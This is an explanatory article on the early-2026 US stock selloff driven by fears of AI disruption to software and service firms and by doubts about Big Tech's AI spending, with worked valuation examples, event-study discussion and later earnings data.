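# The AI "doom loop" in stock markets, February 2026: fear of disruption and fear of wasted spending

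## What Bloomberg reported, and how share prices reflect expectations

The AI "doom loop" refers to a run of falling share prices in the United States in early 2026, when investors sold both the companies that artificial intelligence (AI) seemed to threaten and the companies spending the most to build it. The name comes from a Bloomberg article, Wittenstein and Vlastelica's *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (2026), which Fortune republished on Sunday, 15 February 2026. Bloomberg published its own version the same day, according to *AI Worries Erase $1 Trillion From Big Tech Firms*, a summary on the payments news site PYMNTS.

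### The two fears

Jeran Wittenstein and Ryan Vlastelica described a market caught between two worries. One was that AI would upend entire parts of the economy, so investors were dumping shares in any company that looked even slightly replaceable. Disruption fear, as this is called, is the fear that AI will take customers or pricing power (the ability to raise prices without losing buyers) from existing companies. Within a couple of weeks, it had hit real estate services, wealth managers, insurance brokers and logistics firms, often just after a company released a new AI product.

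The other worry, payback fear, concerned Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, the parent of Google. Investors doubted that the hundreds of billions of dollars these companies were spending on AI each year would bring big returns any time soon. Wittenstein and Vlastelica called the two fears "increasingly at odds" and quoted Julia Wang, an investment officer at Nomura, who thought they could not both be true.

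The four companies are hyperscalers, which means they run data centers on an enormous scale, either to rent out computing power over the internet or to run their own services. Capital expenditure, or capex, is their spending on things that last for years, such as buildings, chips and other equipment, as opposed to wages or electricity. The article put the four companies' expected capex for 2026 at more than $600 billion.

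The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) described the same two fears in a newsletter also dated 15 February. He wrote that people worried that AI investment would not pay off, while investors looked for the next industry to sell in case AI disrupted it. He called these sales "scare trades" and saw little sense in them.

### A break with the mood of 2023 to 2025

For three years, AI had mostly been a reason to buy shares. Technology stocks had one of the strongest runs in stock market history between 2023 and 2025 as money flowed into chips, cloud computing and software, according to heise online's *From AI hype to AI fear* (2026). Wittenstein and Vlastelica attributed the rise to hopes that AI would set off a productivity boom. Meta's shares gained nearly 450% from the end of 2022 to the start of 2026, and Alphabet's gained more than 250%. Many people's warnings of a bubble during those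 years did little to slow the rally. Investors also made little effort to separate likely winners from likely losers. They had banked on almost every technology company coming out ahead, according to the headline of Pringle's *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout happened because investors banked that 'almost every tech…'* (2026).

The doubts began before February. Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Sees AI Bubble Coming and Is Betting on What Pops It* (2025) listed several signs of skepticism, including a selloff in the chipmaker Nvidia and a plunge in Oracle's shares after Oracle reported mounting spending on AI. According to Wittenstein and Vlastelica, the change came with the fourth-quarter earnings season, which Microsoft and Meta opened on 28 January 2026. Investors began to lose patience with spending that had not yet produced matching revenue. Heise online dates this change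 a few weeks earlier, around the new year, but the difference matters little because shifts in sentiment have no exact start date.

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek set off a sharp fall in AI shares that later reversed. Many people saw the selling in February 2026 as another overreaction.

### What the headline figures measure

The losses in the article are losses of market value, which is a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. If a company has a billion shares and the price drops from $200 to $180, its market value falls by $20 billion. This can happen without anyone selling $20 billion of shares, because the latest price applies to every share, including those that weren't traded. The drop also doesn't reduce the company's cash.

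Wittenstein and Vlastelica gave two such figures for big technology companies. Over about two weeks, the selling erased more than $1 trillion from the companies investing the most in AI. Further down they gave a total of nearly $1.5 trillion for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The bigger number follows a list of declines with different starting points:

- Microsoft and Amazon had each dropped more than 16% since 28 January, and Amazon was on its longest losing streak in about 20 years.
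- Alphabet was 11% below a recent peak.
- Meta had fallen 13% since a rally that followed its earnings report.

So the $1.5 trillion seems to cover a longer and uneven window. Measuring Alphabet and Meta from their own recent highs also gives a larger total than measuring all four companies from one common date. The two figures describe largely the same companies over overlapping periods, and adding them together would count much of the loss twice. (Readers may also meet a version in which Meta, and not Amazon, lost 16%. That is a slip in EnterpriseAM's *Markets weigh AI's threat to incumbents against big tech's massive spend*, a summary of the Bloomberg report.)

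These are very large sums, but the shares had already risen a lot. A share that gains 250% and then falls 11% is still worth more than three times its starting price.

The third headline figure concerns the Nasdaq 100, an index of 100 large companies on the Nasdaq exchange that leans heavily toward technology. The selling pushed it below its level at the start of the year. The S&P 500, a broader index of about 500 large American companies, was down only 0.1% for the year, according to the market table EnterpriseAM printed beside its summary. Since the giants fell while the S&P 500 stayed almost flat, gains in other shares must have roughly offset their losses.

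Losses at software companies were counted separately. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) reported on 5 February that the software shares in a single iShares fund had lost almost $1 trillion in seven days. Five days later, Fortune (2026) put software's loss at $2 trillion. Adding these figures to Big Tech's $1.5 trillion would be misleading because they cover different groups of companies and different periods, and Microsoft, which sells software and also builds data centers, could easily be included in both counts.

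By the end of 2025, 83% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023, according to Conference Board data in Gulf Times' *'AI scare trade' grips markets amid spending, disruption concerns*. This rise is a weak guide to how much damage anyone expected, because companies have little reason not to list a risk and can be sued for leaving one out.

### Where "doom loop" comes from

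The phrase "doom loop" appears once in the body of the article, near the end, in a remark by Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the financial advice firm Ameriprise. He thought the pessimism had gone too far, but doubted that investors would easily "snap out of the doom loop" and see that fundamentals, such as sales and profits, were strong. He expected them to realize in time that AI can make companies more profitable, after a volatile stretch. Fortune's version used the phrase in its headline, but The Star's reprint six days later, *AI disruption fears rock markets* (2026), did not.

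Economists usually use "doom loop" more strictly, to mean a process in which losses cause further losses. In the standard case, a country's banks hold a lot of its government's bonds. When the bonds lose value, the banks weaken. The government borrows to rescue them, which makes investors trust its bonds even less, so the bonds fall again, weakening the banks further.

Wittenstein and Vlastelica described two groups of shares falling at the same time for different reasons. They did not argue that the drop in Microsoft dragged down wealth managers, or the other way round. The phrase "everything that touches AI" is also too broad, since the article counted the chipmakers Nvidia and Micron as beneficiaries of the spending, with shares that had soared over three years.

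Bloomberg used "doom loop" to describe a mood, but other writers later used it for an actual feedback process. The newsletter Fintech Brainfood described one involving a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In its account, investors raise the money partly by selling their holdings in traditional industries, which speeds up the selloff there. OpenAI then uses the money to get better at replacing office work, which gives investors more reason to sell. This causal claim may or may not be right, but someone could check it against data on where the money came from.

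### How a price depends on distant profits

A company's share price can fall by a fifth in a month even if it loses no customers, because the price reflects what investors expect the company to earn.

The buyer of a share gets part of the cash the company will produce for as long as it exists. Cash that arrives later is worth less today, because the buyer has to wait for it and it may never come. Investors account for this with a discount rate, the yearly return they demand for the wait and the risk. At a discount rate of 9%, a payment of 109 is worth 100 today if it arrives in one year and about 92 if it arrives in two.

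Now suppose that the company's cash flow grows by the same percentage every year, forever. Each year's payment, in today's money, is then a fixed fraction of the one before, and the endless sum shrinks to a short formula:

price = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

The formula works only if growth is lower than the discount rate. Otherwise the sum never settles and the price would be infinite.

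If a company is expected to produce a cash flow of 5 next year, with a discount rate of 9% and growth of 4%, its price is 5 / (0.09 − 0.04), or 100. If investors then come to expect growth of only 2%, the price falls by 29%, to 5 / (0.09 − 0.02), or about 71. The price falls even though next year's expected cash flow is still 5 and nothing has yet gone wrong at the company.

| Next year's cash flow | Discount rate | Expected growth | Price |
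|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 6% | 167 |
| 5 | 9% | 4% | 100 |
| 5 | 9% | 2% | 71 |
| 5 | 10% | 4% | 83 |

The row with 6% growth shows how the price can rise in a boom, with two extra points of expected growth adding 67%. In the last row, investors have the same growth forecast but are more nervous, so they want a return of 10% a year instead of 9%. That change alone lowers the price by 17%.

Most of a share's value comes from cash flows far in the future. In the example with a price of 100, next year's cash flow accounts for less than 5, the first five years together for about 21, and all later years for the other 79.

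Fortune quoted a strategist who told clients that month that the market was pricing in worst-case disruption. The strategist thought this was unlikely to arrive within three to six months, since software companies have multi-year contracts and their customers find it costly to switch. But suppose the contracts protect a company completely for five years, so that growth stays at 4% and only then slips to 2%. The price today still drops from 100 to about 76, because most of the company's value comes from later years. The strategist argued more convincingly in the same note that AI looked more likely to add to software than to replace it, at least in the near term. If that holds over the long run, it changes the growth rate itself.

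The formula is also a reason to be careful about treating a price drop as evidence that a company's prospects have worsened. Investors have to guess the company's growth rate in the 2040s, and a product announcement or a viral blog post can move that guess by a percentage point or two, which is enough to move the price by a quarter. A large fall shows that investors changed their minds about the future, or about how much risk they would accept, but not that they were right to do so.

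Share prices moved in a similar way to the worked example, where the price falls from 20 times next year's cash flow to about 14 times. The Star's *Time to deflate the artificial intelligence doom bubble* (2026), a Reuters column from 27 February, reported that American software services shares had fallen 20% in less than a month and that technology shares had become cheaper relative to the following year's expected earnings. Their premium over the S&P 500 on that measure was the smallest in nearly six years. Ratios would fall like this if investors kept their forecasts for next year roughly unchanged but lowered them for later years. They would also fall if investors applied a higher discount rate, so the ratio alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

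Payback fear affects the sum a little differently, because it involves the near years too. Shareholders are left with free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. A company that takes in 100 and spends 40 on data centers has 60 left to pay out, save or use to buy back shares, but only 5 if it spends 95. The hyperscalers were moving in that direction. Wittenstein and Vlastelica quoted a note by Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, an investment officer at UBS, who expected capex to absorb almost all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, compared with a ten-year average of 40%.

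The one-line formula is of little use for a company in that position, because next year's free cash flow is close to zero and will not grow at a steady rate from there. The company's value depends on a later payoff, so the timing of that payoff matters a great deal. At a 9% discount rate, a payoff of 100 is worth 65 today if it arrives in five years, but 50 if it arrives in eight, which is 23% less. Saglimbene described investors who had once been content for the returns to come at some point "in the future" and who now wanted to know when.

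## How AI product launches led investors to sell exposed companies

Fear of disruption hit software companies first and hardest. In the second week of February 2026 it spread to insurance brokers, wealth managers, property services firms and logistics companies, at about one industry a day, and on 23 February it reached IBM.

### Why software fell first

Most business software now comes as software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent by subscription and use over the internet. Vendors often charge per "seat", meaning per employee with a login, so their revenue depends on how many people their customers employ. AI could lower that number. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) gives the basic case, in which a company might find that ten AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) can do the work of 100 employees. The company would then need far fewer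 seats, even if it kept using the same software.

Suppose a company has 1,000 customer service employees and pays $100 a month for each employee's software seat, or $1.2 million a year. It then brings in AI agents to answer the simpler questions and lets its staff shrink to 700. It still uses the software, but now pays $840,000 a year, 30% less. To recover the lost $360,000, the vendor would have to raise the price of a seat to about $143 a month or find a way to charge for the agents' work.

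The vendor's profit can fall much faster than its revenue. If a third of its business comes from customers who make the same cut, its total revenue drops by 10%, say from 100 to 90. Most of its costs are salaries for engineers and salespeople. If its total costs stay at 80, profit halves from 20 to 10. The loss would come slowly, though, because customers with contracts of a year or more can usually give up seats only at renewal.

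Paul Wick, chief investment officer at Seligman Investments, told Struta (2026), a reporter at S&P Global Market Intelligence, that job cuts at large corporations were already hurting companies that charge this way. Their growth had slowed well before the selloff, falling quickly from about 30% in the pandemic years of 2021 and 2022 to a low in early 2025, then recovering slightly and levelling off. Corporate technology departments were also putting much of their new money into AI instead of more software features, so software companies were losing some sales to AI before it had replaced any of their products.

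A customer could also cancel the software and have an AI coding tool build a substitute. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an example from December 2025. Lee Robinson of the AI coding company Cursor wrote that Cursor had replaced its paid content management system with one it built itself, saving tens of thousands of dollars. The old supplier, Sanity, replied that its product had features the homemade version could not easily copy, such as helping people work together. Cursor is hardly a typical customer, since building software with AI is its business. Dubach cites the payments company Klarna, which dropped Salesforce (software for tracking sales and customers) and Workday (software for personnel and payroll).

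Even customers who keep buying might pay less. Companies hesitate to switch software because they would have to retrain employees who have spent years learning a program's screens and menus. If employees can type a request in plain English, or have an agent operate the software, switching becomes easier and the vendor is less able to raise prices.

A vendor's exposure to AI depends on what its product does. Dubach uses the fund manager Janus Henderson's distinction between systems of record and systems of engagement. Systems of record hold information that a business can't run without, such as its accounts, and companies build their procedures and legal compliance around them. The data firm PitchBook likened replacing one to open-heart surgery. Systems of engagement are the tools people work in, for example to produce content, run basic analytics or handle simple support requests, and much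 of their value lies in the interface. An AI model can replace an interface far more easily than a system that holds years of audited accounts.

Holding a customer's records protects a software vendor against cancellation, but it doesn't help if the customer has fewer employees. Salesforce, for example, holds its customers' sales records but sells them seats, so it can lose revenue when they cut staff. Dubach's conclusion that the pessimists are right about systems of engagement and the optimists about systems of record is therefore too simple.

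### The Claude Cowork plugins

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, on 12 January. On Friday, 30 January, it released 11 open-source plugins that adapted Cowork to particular jobs, including sales, marketing, financial analysis, customer support and legal review.

The S&P software and services index fell 4% four days later, on Tuesday, 3 February, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. JPMorgan's software index lost 7% that day. The S&P index probably fell less because Microsoft's large weight steadies it when smaller companies fall harder. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, lost nearly 20%, and Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, lost 16%. Jeffrey Favuzza, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, named the episode the "SaaSpocalypse".

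*Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) dates the legal plugin's release to 2 February and the big loss to the next 24 hours. Most accounts date the release of all the plugins to 30 January. If they are right, investors had a weekend and a full trading day to think about the plugins before that week's worst selling.

Ford and Reinicke reported that investors didn't see the legal plugin as a major advance on its own. Investors took its four-paragraph announcement seriously because Anthropic's coding tools had already changed how programmers work, and other office jobs looked likely to change next. The selling soon spread beyond American software companies to London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data, and to the Indian outsourcing companies Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys.

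Two more Anthropic releases moved software shares that month, in opposite directions. On 20 February the company announced Claude Code Security, which looks for software vulnerabilities and drafts fixes for a person to review, and security companies' shares fell. On 24 February it announced plugins that connect Cowork to existing products from Salesforce, Intuit, Docusign and others instead of bypassing them. SaaS shares jumped but did not make up their earlier losses.

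### How much software lost

Reports put losses in the software rout at about $300 billion, almost $1 trillion and $2 trillion. These figures cover different periods and partly different companies.

| Loss | Period | Companies counted |
|---|---|---|
| $285 billion (4%) | One day, 3 February | S&P software and services index |
| Almost $1 trillion | Seven days to about 4 February | Companies in an iShares software fund |
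| About $2 trillion (32%) | September 2025 peak to the first week of February | Companies in the same fund |
| 25% | 12 January to 23 February | S&P software and services index |
| More than 33% | 28 October 2025 to 10 April 2026 | S&P software and services index |

The smallest figure, about $300 billion, is a single day's loss. Kahn applies it to technology stocks in general, with software hit especially hard, so sources disagree on which stocks even this figure covers.

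Ford and Reinicke's figure of almost $1 trillion refers to the market value of the companies whose shares the fund holds. The fund itself is far too small to have lost that much.

The $2 trillion loss seems to be measured from the fund's peak in September, although Dubach gives it in a sentence about the week after the plugins came out. The same sentence gives the fund's 32% fall from that peak. If so, the two trillion-dollar figures are consistent, and roughly half of the loss since September came in a single week. Software shares had been falling for months before Anthropic released any plugins, so the launches can't explain the whole $2 trillion.

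### One industry a day

On Monday, 9 February, the S&P 500 insurance index fell 3.9%. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*, reported that Willis Towers Watson lost 12%, its worst day since November 2008, while Arthur J. Gallagher lost 9.9% and Aon 9.3%. Hughes traced the selling to a new app from Insurify, a private company that runs an insurance comparison site. The app let people compare car insurance prices inside ChatGPT.

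This explanation has two problems. Insurify had launched the app on 3 February, six days before the shares fell, and the app compares car insurance for individuals, whereas Aon and Willis mainly arrange insurance for businesses. Alpert's *The Latest AI Selloff*, in Barron's, attributed the fall to a different app, which the Spanish insurer Tuio released that Monday to sell home insurance through ChatGPT. Since two financial publications gave different products as the cause, the product probably mattered less than investors' existing mood.

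Matthew Palazola, an insurance analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought such tools might threaten some of the brokers' consulting work but would mostly make brokers more productive. Even Insurify's co-founder, Giorgos Zacharia, told S&P Global that the sell-off was possibly an "overreaction". By Thursday's close, Willis shares had recovered slightly and were down 10.9% for the week, but Gallagher's loss had grown to 17.9%.

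A tax planning tool from Altruist, a private company that supplies technology and other services to independent financial advisers, prompted investors to sell shares of wealth managers on Tuesday. Schwab lost 7.4%, LPL 8.3%, Raymond James 8.8% and Ameriprise 6.2%, while the S&P 500 slipped only 0.3%, according to the Barron's article *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*. Advisers use the tool to tailor strategies for their clients, as ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026) explained, so it helps the people investors feared it would replace. A narrower reason to sell Schwab is that Altruist competes with it to hold the accounts of advisers' clients, and a better tool might win some of that business. But ordinary competition between two companies doesn't justify marking down the whole profession. Barron's suggested that shareholders were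 already looking for threats and latched onto this one.

On Wednesday the selling spread to companies that lease, manage and sell commercial buildings for their owners. CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle each lost 12% and Cushman & Wakefield 14%, The Edge Singapore reported. Jade Rahmani, an analyst at Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, thought investors were leaving businesses that charge high fees and employ a lot of people, because these looked vulnerable to AI. Rahmani did not link the selling to a particular product.

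CBRE fell another 8.8% on Thursday, bringing its two-day loss to 20%, according to Geosquare's *Real Estate Stocks Plunge as AI-Driven Job Loss Concerns Intensify* (2026). Investors had begun to ask whether companies with fewer office workers would need fewer offices as well as fewer software seats, and an index of office owners fell 4.2%. A month later, DW found that the values of the property services firms had largely stagnated since the fall.

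On the same Thursday, 12 February, Algorhythm Holdings put out a news release about its AI system for freight, which is meant to reduce the distance trucks drive empty. The Florida company had owned a karaoke machine business until the previous August. The Russell 3000 trucking index fell 6.6%, according to Bloomberg's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* (2026). Shares in C.H. Robinson, which matches shippers with truckers, fell 15%. Root's *How a Former Karaoke Company Slammed Freight Stocks* reports that two other freight brokers also fell, Expeditors by 13% and RXO by 21%.

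Bloomberg put Algorhythm's market value at $6 million. Dezember and Berger, in *Meet the Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks*, put it at less than $3 million and noted that the company had not yet signed a software client in the United States. Some logistics shares had fallen more than 20% by midday, then recovered a little as traders worked out what had caused the panic.

Algorhythm had already claimed on the Monday, citing a white paper, that its system cut empty miles by 70%. *This trucking company is AI's latest casualty* (Assis, 2026) reported that Jonathan Chappell, an analyst at Evercore ISI, still called the Algorhythm news "the best and only reason" he had heard for the fall. His remark shows how analysts explain a drop by looking for news that came out before it, and in February 2026 there was always some AI news to find.

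The launches seem to have mattered mostly because they drew investors' attention to particular industries. Investors had just watched software shares collapse and were looking for the next industry at risk. The industries they sold all earn fees for office work such as comparing, matching, advising and negotiating. But a 15% drop in C.H. Robinson is very weak evidence about what Algorhythm's product can do.

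### IBM and COBOL

On Monday, 23 February, IBM's stock had its steepest one-day fall since 2000. Reuters attributed the fall to Anthropic's statement that AI can modernize COBOL, in a headline cited in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026).

COBOL is a programming language from around 1960. Many banks, insurers and payment companies still depend on it for their core systems, which often run on IBM's large mainframe computers. Moving off these systems is slow and risky, so customers have paid IBM and consulting firms for decades to maintain or gradually replace them. If AI can read old COBOL and rewrite it in a modern language, that work becomes cheaper and customers have less reason to stay on the mainframe.

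In this case, at least, the product matched the business that investors sold. It is much less clear how soon the product might affect that business. James Cortada, a historian of information technology who worked at IBM for years, told Kahn that companies have taken four decades to move from COBOL to languages such as C++ and Java. Businesses do change slowly to limit their risks, as Cortada argued, but the cost of the work also contributed to the delay, and AI would reduce that cost.

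### Two event studies

The falls described so far don't take into account how the shares would have moved without the news. Researchers use event studies to estimate this. They first measure how a share normally moves with a benchmark, such as a stock index. Then they subtract the move they would expect from the move that happened, and the difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

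Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the benchmark, and α is its usual return when the benchmark stays flat. Suppose a share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. If the benchmark falls 2%, the share should fall 2.4%. If the share falls 5% instead, its abnormal return is −2.6%.

*The Gross Margin Paradox* (Sharma, 2026) studied how the shares of 135 SaaS firms in 18 countries reacted to the plugins of 30 January. The mean buy-and-hold abnormal return was −21.31%. This measure compares each share's compounded return over the whole period with the benchmark's. Most of the loss probably built up over several weeks, given that the S&P software index fell only 4% on 3 February.

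Sharma also found that the kind of company that lost most changed over time. On the first day, the biggest losers were shares that usually swing most with the market. Over five days, they were companies with high gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product). Over thirty days, losses depended most on how much debt a company had.

The gross margin result is the paradox in the title. Investors have long taken a high margin to mean that competitors can't easily copy a product. Sharma suggests that it may now mean the opposite, because a company whose value lies almost entirely in its code has little else to protect it from an AI that writes code. This is plausible, but a more ordinary explanation is that high-margin software companies often expect more of their profits far in the future, so by the pricing formula their shares would fall further after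 any loss of confidence.

Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, found that revenue growth predicted software companies' share-price changes since the start of the year better than margins did. Companies growing by more than 20% a year had risen, and slower ones had fallen. Sharma's analysis covered a different period and set of companies, so both results may be right. Either way, investors weren't selling all software companies.

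A thirty-day window is also long for a study of this kind. Company results, a second round of Anthropic releases and plenty of other news came out in February, so the abnormal return includes the effects of all that news as well as the plugins. The 135 firms are also not 135 independent pieces of evidence if investors sold them on the same days for the same reason.

Gong's event study of the COBOL episode is much smaller, with 31 companies. Eight are vendors that earn money from old computer systems, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant. Sixteen are financial companies that use such systems, including JPMorgan, AIG and American Express. The other seven are software and infrastructure companies that serve as a control group. Gong estimated α and β from trading between 120 and 20 days before the event, then added up the abnormal returns over three trading days centred on 24 February.

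The vendors' mean abnormal return was −6.39% (standard error 1.40 percentage points), and the financial users' was −2.61% (standard error 0.57 percentage points). It makes sense that the vendors did worse, because cheaper modernization threatens the companies that sell it. But shares of the banks that buy it also fell, even though it should save them money.

Almost the whole effect Gong measured occurred on 23 February, the day IBM's shares crashed. When the window starts a day later, the vendors' abnormal return is only −0.92%, and the financial users' is slightly positive, at 0.26%. IBM is one of only eight vendors, so every eight percentage points it lost lowered the group's average by one point.

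The benchmark is a bigger problem, because Gong used the average of seven control companies (Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake), and several of these were themselves among the main targets of disruption fear. The abnormal return of −6.39% therefore means that the vendors did worse than software companies during a software rout. Their loss against the market as a whole could have been quite different. Bank shares normally have little to do with software shares, so the effect of any ordinary banking news from those three days also counts as abnormal. Investors were also reacting on those days to a bleak economic scenario from the research firm Citrini.

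Gong calls the exercise exploratory, and the remaining results support that description. Across all 31 companies, being a vendor was associated with an extra loss of 2.6 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. How often a company's filings mentioned COBOL, mainframes and similar terms had no clear effect. The pattern changed around 5 March, when Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs. The vendors were flat, while the financial users fell 3.06%.

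Sharma's study supports the view that software shares fell far more than usual after the plugins appeared. Gong's study adds a little evidence that investors distinguished between sellers and buyers of the same service.

### The argument over the selling

Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage Jonestrading, told Ford and Reinicke that the selling was not an overreaction. He said people had talked for two years about how AI would change the world, and in the past few weeks he had seen signs of it in practice. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, said of the legal plugin, "While today it's legal tech, tomorrow it might be sales or marketing or finance."

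Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why you shouldn’t worry about AI eating the stock market* that the software rout reminded Marta Norton, chief investment strategist at Empower, of the phone maker BlackBerry. BlackBerry survived the iPhone, but its shares have lost 98% of their value since 2008.

The established companies' own AI products did little to reassure investors. Microsoft had just reported that 15 million of its hundreds of millions of customers were paying for its Copilot assistant.

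Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, wrote that investors were pricing in a doomsday scenario that was "extremely overblown". He argued that many customers would not risk their data by moving it to new AI systems until the move was safer. Wick told Struta that there was no real sign of corporations leaving big SaaS vendors for software they had built themselves with AI. Company results at the time were consistent with his view. Ford and Reinicke pointed out that neither Salesforce nor ServiceNow, whose software manages technical support and other internal requests, had missed its earnings targets or told investors that it was losing customers because of AI.

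This is good evidence against the idea that customers were already leaving, but it can't settle much about later years, which O'Rourke and Ader were discussing. The 2025 results would not reflect customers' plans to cut seats at their next renewal.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that "the markets got it wrong" because AI agents will use existing software instead of replacing it. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry, so Huang has an interest in calming fears about AI. But his argument is reasonable, since an agent that looks up a customer's order, for example, still needs a database that contains it.

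Even so, Huang's argument doesn't account for lost seats. In the earlier example, the company kept its software and its agents used it, but the vendor still lost 30% of the revenue. Vendors' revenue therefore depends largely on whether they can charge for what agents do. Goldman Sachs expects that they can. It forecasts, as cited by Dubach, that the application software market will grow by 13% a year to $780 billion in 2030, with agents making up more than 60% of it.

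That forecast is bullish, but it leaves less than $312 billion for everything other than agents. With 13% annual growth over five years, the market would have been about $420 billion in 2025. If agents were only a small part of that, even the optimists expect revenue from everything else to shrink by a quarter or more. Existing vendors would do well only if they, rather than Anthropic or a start-up, sold most of the agents.

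Kahn uses the history of print shops as a reason to doubt that AI will kill software companies. After desktop publishing arrived in the 1980s, the number of American print shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995, because the new tools made it easier to open one. People had predicted the end of commercial print shops, since any office could now design and print its own documents. Typesetters and paste-up artists did lose their jobs, competition cut into profit margins, and the industry later consolidated. This history is less reassuring for shareholders, because an industry's owners can earn less even as it grows.

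Economists have long studied the choice between buying software and building it, as part of the theory of the firm. Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize for work in this field, told Kahn that AI strengthens the case for both. It helps vendors tailor their products to each customer, which favours buying. But vendors who lock in their customers' data, or charge them to move it, give those customers a reason to build, or at least to threaten to. The threat alone could lower prices at the next renewal.

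### What software companies reported

Good results did not reverse these losses at first. By early March, ServiceNow, Salesforce, the security company CrowdStrike and the game software maker Unity had all beaten earnings expectations, but their shares were still down 21% to 59% for the year, according to Temple's *The Speculation That AI Will Eat Software Companies, Let’s Clear It Up* (2026). On 9 April, the iShares software fund closed at its lowest level since November 2023, and an index of SaaS companies was down almost 40% for the year, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026).

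The S&P software and services index reached its low point the next day, 10 April. *Momentum, leveraged trading keep software stocks on roller coaster* (Carew and McGee, 2026) reports that the index then gained 33% during a mostly solid earnings season, fell again and partly recovered. In late August it was still more than 12% below its October 2025 record. Some of the swing came from traders who buy whatever is rising, so neither the crash nor the rebound is a pure measure of software's prospects.

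Profits gave the recovery firmer support. In late August the index's companies were on course for second-quarter earnings growth of 24.4%, up from the 16.4% analysts had expected on 1 July. Analysts also raised their forecasts for full-year 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in early October. Jose (2026) reported in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that the index was by then at its highest since November 2025 and up 5% for the year.

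Security software stocks reversed most sharply. Investors sold them in February after Anthropic released its tool for finding weaknesses in code, because they saw AI as a competitor to these companies. CrowdStrike was down 21% for the year in early March. By October, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all more than doubled since January because companies were spending heavily to protect themselves in the age of AI.

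Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, told Jose that the SaaSpocalypse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. Companies did not abandon their software vendors in 2026, and the investors who sold in April because they expected that to happen soon were wrong.

Earnings are a poor measure of lost seats, however, because a company can raise its profits by cutting costs while its sales weaken. Revenue and contracts are better measures, and Salesforce's are especially useful because it is so large and depends so much on seats. On 2 December it reported revenue of $11.63 billion for the quarter ended 31 October, up 13% from a year earlier and above analysts' expectations. Its shares then fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

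Investors disliked Salesforce's forecast. The company expected revenue to grow by only 8% to 10% in the following quarter, to between $12.14 billion and $12.29 billion, whereas analysts had hoped for $12.34 billion. The middle of the company's range is just 1% below that. Salesforce's cash flow was also weaker than expected.

The slowdown from 13% is mostly due to an acquisition. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) noted that Informatica, a data management company Salesforce had bought, supplied $470 million of the quarter's revenue. Salesforce did not yet own Informatica in the same quarter of 2025, and without it revenue would have grown by about 8%. In the following quarter, most of the year-earlier figure also includes Informatica, so growth of 8% to 10% would be no slower than the underlying rate. For a company that investors had written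 off in February, 8% is respectable, though well below the growth SaaS companies used to have.

Renewals are harder to judge. The closest measure is contracted revenue, which customers have agreed to pay but Salesforce has not yet earned. The amount due within a year grew by 14% to $33.6 billion, again partly because of Informatica, and the total grew by 10% to $65.3 billion, according to 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's filing. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, told analysts that seats were "durable" and that Salesforce had extended the length of its contracts across all segments.

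The figures fit the first claim better than the second. Contracted revenue due in more than a year, calculated by subtracting the part due within a year from the total, grew by only about 6%. It should have grown fastest if customers were committing for longer. Salesforce also expected growth in contracted revenue due within a year to slow to 9% in the next quarter, below the 11% analysts had forecast. This is roughly what the early stages of seat losses would look like, but it is also normal for a large, mature company, and it does not show that customers were leaving.

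Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, said the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when more data centers will be running and AI coding could become a bigger threat to traditional software companies.

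## Why Big Tech's AI spending unsettled investors

Investors were selling shares in software companies that AI might disrupt, but they were also selling shares in the companies paying to build AI, for fear that the spending might not pay off. This second fear surfaced when Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon reported earnings between 28 January and 5 February 2026. All four reported strong growth and were spending heavily on data centers. Shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon fell the day after each company's report, while Meta's rose 10%.

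### Four earnings reports

Microsoft (2026) reported on 28 January that its quarterly revenue had grown by 17% to $81.3 billion. Azure, which rents out computing power, grew by 39%. Capital expenditure for the quarter was $37.5 billion, about two thirds of it on short-lived equipment, mainly processors.

Microsoft's shares fell nearly 5% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2026), and closed 10% lower on Thursday. The drop erased $357 billion of market value, the second-largest one-day loss in stock market history, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). The largest was Nvidia's $593 billion loss after DeepSeek released its low-cost model.

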